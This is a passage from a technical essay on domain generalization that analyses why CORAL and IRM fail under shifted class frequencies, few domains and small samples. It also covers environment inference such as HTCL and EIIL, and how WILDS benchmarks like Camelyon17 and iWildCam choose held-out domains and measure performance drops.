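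This problem doesn't arise in Camelyon17-WILDS. Koh and colleagues kept nearly all the tumour patches and then sampled an equal number of normal ones for each hospital and split, so $p_d$ is one half everywhere. CORAL still did worse than ERM there, so there must be another reason. One possible explanation is that the mix of cancer stages differs between the training hospitals. The formula also applies to subgroups of the tumour class, with $p_d$ as the share of late-stage tumours. CORAL would then penalize features that distinguish large tumours from small ones. The result could also be due to chance, because accuracy at the test hospital varied a lot between training runs. The researchers tried three penalty strengths, and the weakest did best at the validation hospital.

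Class frequencies differ between cameras in iWildCam. About a third of the photographs contain no animal, and each camera records its own mix of species, so a feature for the presence of an animal would have a different mean at nearly every camera. Yet CORAL scored slightly higher than ERM on unseen cameras in the original baselines (a macro F1 of 32.8 against 31.0). Any class information CORAL lost must have mattered less than what it gained, perhaps from relying less on backgrounds or from sampling all cameras equally.

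One remedy is to match features within each class, comparing tumour patches only with tumour patches and healthy patches only with healthy ones. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) cites several methods that do this. Matching within classes removes the effect of unequal class frequencies but not the effect of unequal cancer stages, because stage varies within the tumour class.

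### IRM and features that look stable

For the usual losses, IRM's requirement of a single best classifier amounts to a simpler condition, which Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, state as

$$\mathbb{E}_1[Y \mid \phi(X)=z] = \mathbb{E}_2[Y \mid \phi(X)=z]$$

for every feature value $z$ that occurs at both hospitals. A given feature value has to imply the same average label everywhere.

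A shortcut that works equally well at all training hospitals meets this condition. Suppose that a tenth of the patients at each hospital have a collapsed lung, and that 80% of them and 5% of the other patients have a chest drain. Then 64% of the patients with a drain have a collapsed lung at every hospital. IRM therefore does not push the model to discard the drain, and the model can go on missing collapsed lungs in untreated patients. Adding more hospitals with the same treatment habits would not fix this.

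IRM can also reject a good feature. The blurred shape from the earlier example fails IRM's condition because it most likely meant a deer at one camera and a boar at another where deer were rare, even though deer looked the same at both. Like CORAL, IRM can treat a feature as unreliable when only the class frequencies differ.

Even if unreliable features vary between hospitals, IRM needs data from enough hospitals to identify them. Suppose a detector can use two features of a patch that have nothing to do with tumours, stain darkness and scan sharpness. Each has a variance of 1, and its average in healthy patches is the negative of its average in tumour patches.

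| | Darkness of tumour patches | Sharpness of tumour patches | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Hospital 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Hospital 3 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

If a researcher trains on hospitals 1 and 2, neither darkness nor sharpness alone meets IRM's condition. Their sum does, because it has the same relation to tumours at both hospitals. At hospital 3 the relation reverses, so a classifier that uses the sum would label most tumour patches healthy. Training on all three hospitals would have ruled out the sum. Each hospital adds one equation that a combination of features has to satisfy, and two adjustable weights can generally satisfy two equations but not three.

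Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, while $d_e$ others, the environmental features, vary between domains. Tumours are equally common everywhere, the data from each domain is unlimited, and the image is a linear function of the features. With $E$ training domains, the best solution to IRM's problem relies only on the fixed features if and only if

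$$E > d_e.$$

With fewer domains, some combination of environmental features passes IRM's invariance test and lowers the training loss, so IRM's objective is lower for a solution that includes it. Under further conditions, a predictor that uses only environmental features can have lower training error than the predictor IRM is supposed to find.

Camelyon17-WILDS has three training hospitals, so this theorem would allow at most two environmental features, but the two dyes, the scanner and tissue thickness already make four. The 243 training cameras in iWildCam would allow far more if they differed in independent ways, as the proof requires. However, ten cameras along one forest path are closer to one independent domain than to ten.

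The result for nonlinear models is more pessimistic. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the fixed features on images resembling the training domains and all features on everything else. In training, it looks almost exactly like the predictor IRM should find. It departs from that predictor on a fraction of the training data no larger than

$$p_\epsilon = \exp\{-d_e \min(\epsilon-1, (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\},$$

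where $\epsilon$ sets how large a region around each training domain counts as familiar. With 1,000 environmental features and $\epsilon = 1.5$, that is about three images in 100 trillion. IRM's penalty on this predictor is tiny, but at a sufficiently different hospital the predictor behaves like ERM. If the environmental features reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, it is wrong almost every time.

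This proof shows that IRM's objective allows such a predictor, but not that training a network would produce one. It still undermines the usual argument for IRM, since a low penalty on the training hospitals is no evidence of good performance at a very different one. If the training hospitals cover the range of future hospitals, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM or Group DRO to do just as well as IRM.

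### The simplified penalty in practical IRM

The full IRM problem is too hard to solve for a neural network, so researchers use a simpler test. They treat the network's output as the only feature and check whether multiplying it by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in any domain. With squared loss, this test requires

$$\mathbb{E}_d\big[\phi(X)\,(\phi(X)-Y)\big] = 0$$

in every training domain $d$. Kamath and colleagues show that unreliable features can pass it even when the full version of IRM would reject them.

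Their example has two binary inputs, which we can think of as cell shape and stain. The label $Y$ is 1 for tumour and −1 for healthy tissue. Shape indicates the right label in 90% of patches at every hospital. Stain indicates the wrong one with probability $\beta$, which is 20% at one training hospital and 25% at the other. Let $a$ be the model's output when both inputs indicate tumour, and $b$ its output when shape indicates tumour but stain does not. The outputs for the opposite inputs are $-a$ and $-b$. The test then becomes

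$$a^2(0.9-0.8\beta) + b^2(0.1+0.8\beta) = a(0.9-\beta) + b(\beta-0.1).$$

A model that ignores stain has $a=b$, and the equation gives $a=b=0.8$ (or a useless model with $a=b=0$). But a model that depends heavily on stain, with $a \approx 0.96$ and $b \approx 0.29$, also satisfies the equation. Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so any pair that satisfies the equation for two values of $\beta$ satisfies it for all values. Adding more hospitals therefore does not rule out the stain-dependent model, and practical IRM yields that model because it has the lower training loss.

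| Method | $a$ | $b$ | Loss at hospital 1 | Loss at hospital 2 | Loss where stain misleads 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Practical IRM relies on stain even more than ERM does, and it has the highest loss of the three models when stain becomes misleading. All three give the same yes-or-no answers and differ only in confidence, so the example is milder than it looks.

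The outcome also depends on the numbers. If shape is right only 75% of the time and stain misleads in 10% and 20% of patches, practical IRM finds the same solution as full IRM, while ERM follows the stain. Kamath and colleagues trained small networks on coloured digits that correspond to these two cases. IRM easily beat ERM in the case where theory favours it. In the other, the two performed about equally, so the practical consequence was a lost advantage rather than a disadvantage. (A second network, which processed digit and colour separately, showed the failure more clearly.)

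Whether a relation that is stable across the training domains will hold elsewhere depends on how domains can vary. Kamath and colleagues prove that two domains are almost always enough for full IRM if the inputs and labels take finitely many values and the data distribution is an analytic function of some underlying parameter, as in the example with shape and stain. The behaviour of an analytic function on a small interval determines the rest of the function. If the distribution is only continuous, even infinitely many training domains may not be enough, because the relation can change outside the range they cover. Nobody knows whether hospitals vary analytically, so the theorem shows when IRM could work but gives little reason to expect that it will.

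### Cameras with few photographs

The results above assume unlimited data from each domain, but the median camera in iWildCam has only 194 photographs, and the smallest has one. The WILDS baselines for CORAL and IRM sample all cameras equally, so a photograph from a camera with ten photographs counts 100 times as much as one from a camera with 1,000.

Small samples make it hard to tell whether a relation is the same at two cameras. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three domains in which one input predicts the label correctly exactly 75% of the time. Practical IRM finds the correct solution. When they change these rates by at most half a percentage point, as sampling error might, the only model that still passes the exact test is one that ignores its input. At a camera with 194 photographs, the standard error of a 75% rate is about 3.1 percentage points, six times as large as that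 change. Reducing it to half a point would take 7,500 photographs.

In practice IRM penalizes violations of the test instead of forbidding them, so it tolerates some sampling error. The right penalty strength depends on the amount of data. A strength that suits a camera with 8,000 photographs may be far too high for one with 50, but IRM applies the same strength to both.

CORAL has a similar difficulty. By default it estimates each camera's means and covariances from eight images at a time. If a feature has variance $\sigma^2$ and the same true mean at two cameras, two samples of eight will still differ in their means, and the expected squared difference is

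$$\frac{\sigma^2}{8} + \frac{\sigma^2}{8} = \frac{\sigma^2}{4}.$$

Part of the penalty is therefore for differences that don't exist. The covariance estimates are even less reliable, because the ResNet-50 used for iWildCam produces 2,048 features, and eight images are too few to determine how they all vary together.

IRM did especially badly on iWildCam, with a macro F1 less than half that of ERM. Koh and colleagues suspect a bias in the way they estimate its penalty. The penalty is the square of a domain's average gradient, which measures how much rescaling the output would change the loss. Squaring a noisy average makes it too large, so the usual implementation splits the images in two and multiplies the average gradients of the halves. This works if the halves are independent. In a small domain sampled without replacement they are not, since a photograph in one half can't also be in the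 other. For a camera with $n$ photographs, an average gradient of $\bar g$ and a variance of $s^2$ between photographs, the expected estimate is

$$\bar g^2 - \frac{s^2}{n-1}.$$

If a camera has two photographs whose gradients are 1 and −1, the average gradient and the true penalty are both zero, but the estimate is −1. If the model changes so that the gradients become 10 and −10, the estimate falls to −100. Training can therefore reduce the objective by making the predictions for these two photographs worse.

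With 194 photographs, the error is only $s^2/193$, so any serious damage would have to come from cameras with far fewer photographs. Koh and colleagues say that their suspicion needs further investigation, and the RxRx1 results are a reason to doubt it. RxRx1's training batches average more than 1,200 images, yet IRM's accuracy there was only 8.2%, far below ERM's. Small domains can't explain that result, so IRM may also have had some other problem on iWildCam.

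### Finding domains with an algorithm

Many of these failures come from the choice of groups, so a natural response is environment inference, in which an algorithm divides the training data without relying on the metadata. Koh and colleagues mention two ways to do this for distributionally robust optimization. Some methods, such as that of Sohoni and colleagues (2020), form groups by clustering, while others give more weight to individual images with a high loss. Either could help in the example of the easy and hard cases, where the hospital averages hide a gap between 0.1 and 0.9. The weakness of weighting by loss is that mislabelled images also have high losses.

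For methods that look for stable features, the inferred domains should differ in the unstable ones. *Quantitatively Measuring and Contrastively Exploring Heterogeneity for Domain Generalization* proposes a way to find such domains. Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2023) argue that two images of the same class share whatever defines the class, so the differences between them mostly come from features that a model should ignore. A good division would put similar images of a class in the same domain and dissimilar ones in different domains. They measure this by summing the following quantity over all images:

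$$\log \frac{\text{average distance to images of the same class in the same domain}}{\text{average distance to images of the same class in other domains}}.$$

Distances are measured between the features of a trained network. Suppose a set of deer photographs contains day and night images, and two images are 2 units apart if their lighting matches and 8 units apart if it does not. If the day and night images are in separate domains, the log ratio of within-domain to between-domain distance is $\log(2/8) \approx -1.4$. If both domains contain an even mixture, it is close to zero. Lower values mean the domains differ more.

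The procedure, called HTCL, starts from the original domain labels and repeats three steps:

1. Train a network to classify the images and, at the same time, to make the measure above as low as possible for the current division.
2. Record the value that the division reaches.
3. Pass the network's features to a second, smaller network, which proposes a new division into the same number of domains.

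After five rounds, HTCL keeps the division with the lowest value. It then discards both networks and trains a new model with the chosen labels. This model learns to give images of the same class similar features across domains, and images of different classes different features within a domain. Training also penalizes differences in covariance, as CORAL does.

The third step is partly meant to stop all the images from ending up in one domain, but the printed formula gives a lower loss when they do. With three domains, the loss is 0.33 if every image is in the same one and 1.10 if they are spread evenly. The code presumably does something different.

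Tong and colleagues tested HTCL on four image collections, holding out each domain in turn. One collection, PACS, has 9,991 pictures of seven kinds of object, and its domains are art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Another has 24,330 wildlife photographs from four of the camera locations in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*.

| Method | PACS | Four cameras | Average over four collections |
|---|---|---|---|
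| ERM | 85.5% | 46.1% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 86.2% | 47.6% | 70.4% |
| HTCL | 88.6% | 50.9% | 72.1% |

Most of HTCL's lead probably comes from something other than its inferred domains. The researchers took the scores for ERM and CORAL from earlier publications. HTCL also uses SWAD, which averages a network's weights over the course of training and can improve performance by itself. The fairest test is the researchers' own comparison on PACS, where HTCL reached 88.2% with the original labels, only 0.4 percentage points less than with the inferred ones. It also reached 88.2% when they replaced their method of dividing the data with ordinary k-means clustering.

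Gains were larger in an additional experiment. With HTCL's labels, accuracy on PACS rose from 84.4% to 88.1% for Group DRO and from 86.2% to 88.3% for CORAL. The scores with the original labels are the same as the published ones, and Tong and colleagues don't say whether the new runs used weight averaging. Both methods ended up close to the 88.2% that HTCL reached with the original labels, as one would expect if something other than the labels had produced most of the gain.

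They also tried three earlier methods that infer domains. The best, KerHRM, reached 83.9% on PACS. EIIL (Creager and colleagues, 2021), which uses a biased model to choose the domains, reached 81.7%. Both did worse than ERM, which uses no domains. The researchers adapted the code for these methods and tuned only some of the settings, so better tuning might narrow the difference.

PACS is an easy case for metadata because the original labels already separate the images by style, and a sketch looks nothing like a photograph. Inferred domains could help more with camera images, where one label covers both day and night. HTCL scored 4.8 points higher than ERM on the four cameras, but the researchers did not repeat the test with the original labels there, so it is unknown how much the inferred domains contributed.

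The assumption behind the measure may also fail on such data. Two photographs of elephants can differ in habitat, and two tumour patches can differ in cancer stage. HTCL could assign the images in each pair to different domains and then train the model to ignore the difference, even though habitat and stage help with prediction.

### Two divisions of the same images

A more basic objection to inferring domains for methods such as IRM is that different divisions of the same data can make different features look stable, and there is no way to tell from the data which division is right.

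Suppose a dataset has 1,600 patches, half of them with tumour, and the two clues are again shape and stain. Each clue indicates the right label in 75% of patches, and their errors are independent. The table shows two ways to divide the patches into two domains, each with 400 tumour and 400 healthy patches.

| Clues that are right | Patches | Division A, domains 1 and 2 | Division B, domains 1 and 2 |
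|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 900 | 540 and 360 | 540 and 360 |
| Shape only | 300 | 60 and 240 | 180 and 120 |
| Stain only | 300 | 180 and 120 | 60 and 240 |
| Neither | 100 | 20 and 80 | 20 and 80 |

In division A, shape predicts the label correctly in 75% of patches in both domains, while stain does so in 90% of patches in one domain and 60% in the other. IRM would keep shape and discard stain. In division B, the numbers for shape and stain are reversed, so IRM would keep stain and discard shape.

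Division A might correspond to two real hospitals with different staining procedures, or division B might be the real one, with cell shape as the clue that varies. The 1,600 patches and their labels are identical in both cases, so an algorithm that receives only these has to give the same answer in both and will be wrong in at least one.

The argument assumes that the algorithm receives only the images and their labels, that both clues are informative, and that nothing else favours one clue over the other. It applies to methods that discard features, but much less to Group DRO, which can give extra weight to difficult images without deciding which features are reliable.

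The conclusion does not apply to EIIL, which drops the third premise and uses a biased model to identify the unreliable feature. In a simple version, suppose a model has learned to rely on stain, and the patches are divided into two domains by whether its predictions are right. Stain then predicts the label correctly for every patch in one domain and none in the other, while shape is correct for 75% of patches in both, so IRM keeps shape. But if the model has learned to rely on shape, the same procedure makes IRM discard shape. EIIL's success therefore depends on the first model relying on the unreliable feature. That is plausible for the hip fracture model that relied on scanners and departments, but much less so for the Adelaide model, which seems to have relied mostly on the fractures themselves.

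With metadata, a researcher no longer has to choose between the two divisions on the basis of the images alone. If each patch comes with a hospital number, the researcher can check which clue varies between hospitals. Metadata can help even when it isn't a ready-made domain label. Tong and colleagues mention ZIN (Lin and colleagues, 2022), a method that uses such additional information to help a model learn stable features. An algorithm could likewise consider only divisions based on the scanner, the department or the date, instead of every possible division of the images.

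Training with domain labels requires each unreliable feature's relation to the class label to vary across the recorded domains, while each reliable feature's relation stays the same. Using camera numbers as domains can fail the second requirement, because the species a blurred shape is likely to be depends on which animals live near the camera. Using hospital numbers fails the first requirement for chest drains if every hospital treats patients the same way, because drains then have the same relation to the diagnosis everywhere. In that case, a record of which patients had already been treated would be more useful than data from ten more hospitals.

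## Choosing which domains to hold out

Camelyon17-WILDS assigns three hospitals to training, one to validation and one to the final test. Koh and colleagues had to choose this split from 20 possible ones. They also had to decide whether to hold out hospitals, slides or patches, and which in-distribution score to compare the result with. On this dataset, the choice of hospital and the choice of comparison can each change the apparent drop in performance by more than ten percentage points.

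### The most distinctive hospital

Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. In the original baselines, ERM's accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the validation hospital and 70.3% at the test hospital. The loss at a new hospital was therefore 8.3 points in one case and 22.9 in the other. If the two hospitals had swapped roles, the reported loss might have been about a third as large. (The 84.9% is slightly flattering, because the researchers used that hospital to choose the model's settings and stopping point.)

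The held-out hospital was chosen by how its images looked, not by a model's mistakes. But unusual colours are a likely cause of mistakes, so the choice still favoured a large drop in accuracy. The split therefore works best as a stress test. A model that does well at the most unusual-looking hospital has probably learned to cope with unfamiliar stains, but its score there is a poor estimate of its accuracy at a typical new hospital. Estimating that would require more than one hospital, drawn at random.

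Researchers still use this split. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), for example, uses it as one of five tests of whether models rely on misleading features, such as artifacts of staining or sample collection. But the test hospital also has different patients, so a low score there may not be due to staining.

A low score on the test hospital doesn't by itself show that unfamiliarity was the problem, since the slides could be hard to classify. To check this, Koh and colleagues moved one of the hospital's ten slides into training, and accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Both scores are for the same nine slides, so their difficulty can't explain the 11.9-point gain. Accuracy on this dataset varies a lot between training runs (the official test score has a standard deviation of 6.4 points), so the size of the gain is uncertain.

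### Random cameras and chosen regions

iWildCam assigns cameras to splits at random, so its test cameras are a fair sample of the 323 in the dataset. But this rarely leaves a whole region unseen, because 243 of the cameras are used for training. If a region has five cameras and one is in the test set, the chance that none of the other four is in training is about 0.4%. Testing a model on new regions requires holding out whole regions on purpose, as GlobalWheat does with countries.

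A benchmark that holds out larger units has fewer of them to divide between training and testing. GlobalWheat has 47 imaging sessions but only 12 countries, and holding out continents would leave even fewer units. The researcher has to choose between many small units that may be too similar to the training data and a few large ones that match the intended use.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz avoid choosing a single test domain in DomainBed, their collection of seven image benchmarks, by holding out each domain in turn and training on the rest. But someone still had to choose which domains to include. DomainBed's version of the wildlife data from Beery and colleagues' *Recognition in Terra Incognita* has only four of the original 20 camera locations, and ten classes instead of 15. Each model therefore trains on three locations, whereas Beery and colleagues trained on ten.

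The choice of held-out camera matters a lot there. *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) lists ERM's accuracy with each location held out, using both previously published results and results from a new run.

| Held-out location | Published | New run |
|---|---|---|
| L100 | 59.4% | 57.6% |
| L38 | 49.3% | 40.8% |
| L43 | 60.1% | 57.2% |
| L46 | 43.2% | 38.9% |

L46 is the hardest location in both columns, and its published score is about 17 points below L43's. Studies that use a single test location often use L46.

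A benchmark also needs data for choosing a model's settings. Setting aside a whole hospital for validation imitates the final test, but Camelyon17-WILDS has only four hospitals besides the test one, so this removes a quarter of the possible training hospitals. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe leave-one-domain-out cross-validation as an alternative. For each combination of settings, the researcher trains four models, each on three of the four hospitals, and averages their scores on the hospital each one left out. The final model is then trained on all four hospitals with the best settings. This procedure takes more computation than using a single validation hospital.

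### Wheat density and the in-distribution score

Suppose a wheat detector trained in Europe does worse in North America than in Europe. Koh and colleagues point out that wheat density varies by region and that densely packed heads are harder to detect. If North American fields were denser, even a detector trained and tested there would do worse than the European detector does in Europe.

Write $R(A\to B)$ for the accuracy of a model trained on region $A$ and tested on region $B$, with $E$ for Europe and $N$ for North America. The observed loss has two parts:

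$$R(E\to E)-R(E\to N)=\big[R(E\to E)-R(N\to N)\big]+\big[R(N\to N)-R(E\to N)\big].$$

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty, and the second is the accuracy lost by training in the wrong place. If the European detector scored 75% in Europe and 55% in North America, and a detector trained in North America scored 62% there, then 13 points of the 20-point drop would come from difficulty and 7 from distribution shift. More varied training data might recover the 7 points, but probably not the 13.

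Measuring the second bracket requires a model trained on the test domains. Koh and colleagues discuss this and three more practical comparisons.

| Comparison | Training data | Test data | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Test domains | Test domains | Needs a large labelled training set from the test domains |
| Mixed-to-test | Both | Test domains | One model has to fit both, so it may score lower than a specialist |
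| Train-to-train | Training domains | Training domains | The test domains may be harder or easier |
| Random split | Both, shuffled | Both, shuffled | The test data differs from the official test data |

WILDS uses the test-to-test comparison for none of its datasets, because the test domains never had enough data. For GlobalWheat it uses mixed-to-test, replacing some of the European training images with images from the test countries. Accuracy on the test countries was 63.3% with this mixture and 49.6% without it. For iWildCam it uses train-to-train, which is reasonable when many cameras have been assigned at random, since neither the training cameras nor the test cameras should be much harder than the other set.

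On Camelyon17, the measured loss depends heavily on the comparison. The headline loss of 22.9 points comes from a train-to-train comparison, while the slide experiment uses a mixed-to-test comparison and gives 11.9. The true loss from the shift could be above 11.9, because one slide may not be enough to learn what is typical of a hospital. It could be below 22.9 if the test hospital's slides are harder than the others. The losses in WILDS also can't be used to rank its datasets by severity of shift, since figures such as the 16.0 points on iWildCam and the 13.7 on GlobalWheat come from different comparisons.

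All of these losses may be slightly underestimated, because Koh and colleagues chose every model's settings for performance on unseen domains. The in-distribution models would have scored a little higher with settings chosen for in-distribution performance.

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, apply similar comparisons to the parts of a trained model. They freeze the featurizer and train new classifiers on its features. Three error rates at the test hospital then help to locate the problem:

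- $e_1$ is the lowest error of any classifier that uses these features and learns from the test hospital's labels.
- $e_2$ is the error of the best single classifier for the training and test hospitals together.
- $e_3$ is the error of the original model.

If $e_1$ is high, the features do not separate tumours from healthy tissue at the new hospital. If $e_1$ is low and $e_2$ is high, the features do separate them, but the dividing line is in a different place than at the training hospitals. If only $e_3$ is high, one classifier could have worked for all the hospitals, but training did not find it. In a hypothetical case with $e_1=5\%$, $e_2=8\%$ and $e_3=30\%$, most of the error would come from the classifier, so a better featurizer would be the wrong remedy.

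On Camelyon17, Galstyan and colleagues found that training a model to produce similar features across hospitals could make those features worse at separating the classes at unseen hospitals. An overall test score would have shown only that accuracy was low. Their analysis needs labels from the test hospital, so it can only explain failures after they happen.

### In-distribution images that are too familiar

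Benchmark designers also have to choose the level at which to hold out data for an in-distribution test set. PovertyMap's in-distribution test set is a random sample from the training countries, so some of its images overlap with training images. If each image shows a square 6 km across, and two surveyed villages are 2 km apart in a direction parallel to one side, their images share two thirds of their area. If one village is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a model can recognize the landscape around the second village and predict similar wealth.

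Familiarity with the landscapes around the training villages raises a model's in-distribution score but helps much less in a country the model has never seen. The difference between the two scores then includes the loss of familiar landscapes as well as any effect of crossing a border. A fairer test would hold out whole areas within the training countries, far enough from the training villages that no images overlap.

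Camelyon17 has a similar problem. Its in-distribution patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so the 93.2% accuracy is for new patches from familiar slides. A hospital that already uses the detector would want to know its accuracy on new slides, which may be lower. Some of the 22.9-point gap could therefore come from the change of slide rather than the change of hospital. Holding out one or two slides from each training hospital would separate the two effects, but would leave less training data.

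In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz set aside 20% of the data from each domain for choosing hyperparameters. Camera traps often take several photographs in a burst, so a split that doesn't keep bursts together can put near-copies on both sides. Beery and colleagues avoided this by splitting the images into even and odd days.

### The shifts WILDS left out

Koh and colleagues left candidate datasets out of WILDS for different reasons. On the Yelp, Amazon and driving data, performance fell little or not at all. This doesn't show that shifts to new users or places are usually harmless, because the rejected datasets, like the included ones, were not a random sample.

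The second kind of failure was a large difference in performance that the shift did not cause. Koh and colleagues studied police stops in New York, where the task was to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of having a weapon actually had one. Performance differed greatly between racial groups and locations, but the differences did not shrink when they trained models on the groups or locations with the worst results. Models did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops, so a shortage of training data was not the reason. Koh and colleagues suspect that the data is noisier for some groups, perhaps because of biased policing. Researchers using this dataset as a benchmark would have attributed the differences to distribution shift, even though more representative training data could not fix them.

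The shift in a third candidate may have been too hard. The task was to predict where two proteins bind to DNA in different types of cell. The researchers found that performance dropped on new cell types, but they could not train one model that worked on all the cell types, even with training data from each. The difficulty also varied a lot between splits.

WILDS is a selection of shifts that hurt ERM and that more suitable training data could plausibly address, so it is a sensible place to look for better methods. But estimating how often performance drops at new hospitals or for new users would require a list of deployments drawn up before anyone had measured performance on them.

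The selection also depends on the models available at the time. CLIP reached 96.0% at Camelyon17's test hospital without any special method, so the dataset might not have qualified if CLIP had been the baseline.

This selection should also affect comparisons between methods. A dataset entered WILDS only if ERM did badly on it, with no such requirement for CORAL, IRM or Group DRO. If anything, we would expect this to favour those three methods, so their failure to beat ERM on most of the datasets is more striking than it would be on an unselected collection.

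### Accuracy on the line

A split can cause a large drop in accuracy without separating robust models from fragile ones. If every model lost accuracy in a predictable way, the models would rank the same on familiar and unfamiliar data, and an ordinary test set would identify the best one just as well.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found something close to this on several benchmarks. They trained many models of different kinds and plotted each one's OOD performance against its ID performance. Before plotting, they transformed both scores with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On FMoW, a straight line through 162 models accounted for 98.4% of the variation in the transformed OOD scores. On iWildCam, a line accounted for 88.1% among pretrained models but only 53.6% among models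 trained from scratch. The trend also depended on the choice of ID data. It was weaker on a version of iWildCam with a different ID split.

On Camelyon17, accuracy at the test hospital did not follow a linear trend with in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, it ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation, but strong data augmentation reduced it considerably. Miller and colleagues suggest that the similarity of patches from the same slide or hospital may contribute, because a test set of similar patches contains less information than its size implies.

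They also offer a simple model of how a line can arise. There are two equally common classes, whose features have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $k$ dimensions. In the new domain the mean is $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the standard deviation is $\gamma\sigma$. If $k$ is large, any linear classifier trained without knowledge of $\Delta$ satisfies

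$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy}).$$

With $\alpha/\gamma=0.5$, a model with 97.7% ID accuracy falls to 84.1%, and one with 84.1% falls to 69.1%. The two models keep the same ranking despite these large drops.

The key assumption is that the shift is unrelated to what the models learned. A random shift in many dimensions satisfies this, because its direction is almost perpendicular to any direction that a classifier uses. The assumption would fail if a stain indicated tumour at the training hospitals but healthy tissue at the next one, because the shift would then be along a direction that the models learned to use.

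*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a related distinction, taken from the OoDBench+ benchmark, between diversity shift and correlation shift. In a diversity shift, the test inputs come from a range that training did not cover, such as a new stain colour. In a correlation shift, a misleading association from the training data changes or reverses. Data from a held-out hospital can show either shift or both.

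### Are the benchmarks misspecified?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most of the leading benchmarks can't test what researchers use them for. Their argument has four steps:

1. The benchmarks are meant to show whether a model relies on spurious features, meaning features whose relation to the label is unstable.
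2. A split can show this only if relying on such a feature lowers accuracy in the test domain.
3. If it does, better ID accuracy no longer goes reliably with better OOD accuracy, so the line disappears.
4. Most of the leading benchmarks have the line.

If so, relying on spurious features would not lower a model's score on their splits, and a high score would not be evidence of robustness to such features.

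The second step is stricter than it sounds. Take a detector with two features, cell shape and stain, each with a standard deviation of 1. Shape averages 1 in tumour patches and −1 in healthy ones, at every hospital. Stain averages $t$ and $-t$, where $t=1$ at the training hospitals. Tumour and healthy patches are equally common. If a model adds $b$ times the stain to the shape and calls positive totals tumours, its accuracy is

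$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+bt}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}\right).$$

A model that ignores stain has $b=0$, and the best model on the training hospitals has $b=1$.

| Stain signal $t$ at the test hospital | Accuracy with stain | Accuracy without stain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| −1 | 50.0% | 84.1% |

When the stain signal falls by half, the model that uses stain loses 6.5 points but still outperforms the other model. A benchmark could therefore show a substantial drop and still rank the stain-reliant model higher. The ranking changes only if $t$ falls below about 0.41. An earlier paper by the same lead author, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives a similar condition, requiring the misleading correlation to reverse or weaken enough outside the training data. WILDS requires a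 large performance drop for ERM, which does not ensure that this condition is met.

One reply to the first step is that WILDS was built to reflect realistic deployments, and exposing spurious features was only part of that aim. If hospitals differ in ways that don't change how detectors rank, a split that reproduces those differences is accurate. The objection then applies to the stronger conclusion that a model which passes will also be safe where a shortcut fails. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates that danger with the chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

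The third step is more doubtful, because a line depends on which models are plotted. Suppose stain is informative in training ($t=1$) and useless at the test hospital ($t=0$). The shape signal that models extract from each patch, which was 1 in the formula, is now 0.5 for weak models and 2 for strong ones. As before, the models that use stain have $b=1$.

| Model | Training hospitals | Test hospital |
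|---|---|---|
| Weak, ignores stain | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Weak, uses stain | 85.6% | 63.8% |
| Strong, ignores stain | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Strong, uses stain | 98.3% | 92.1% |

At both levels of skill, using stain raises accuracy in training and lowers it at the test hospital. Yet the correlation between the two transformed scores is 0.86, because the strong models do better everywhere. The split can expose reliance on stain, but in a plot of all four models it would look as though it can't. Real collections of models could easily have the same problem, because they differ in size, design and training time. Teney and colleagues (2023) found that a more diverse set of models produced patterns other than a positive correlation on some real datasets.

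The lack of a linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy is also weak evidence that a split penalizes reliance on spurious features. According to the argument, such splits remove the line, but other causes could remove it too. Camelyon17 may lack one partly because of random variation between models. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated.

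Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when designing new benchmarks. This advice is useful even if correlation is an imperfect test, because a sudden event can break an association that persists despite ordinary differences between hospitals, and a researcher can say in advance which one it should break.

### Images that better models get wrong

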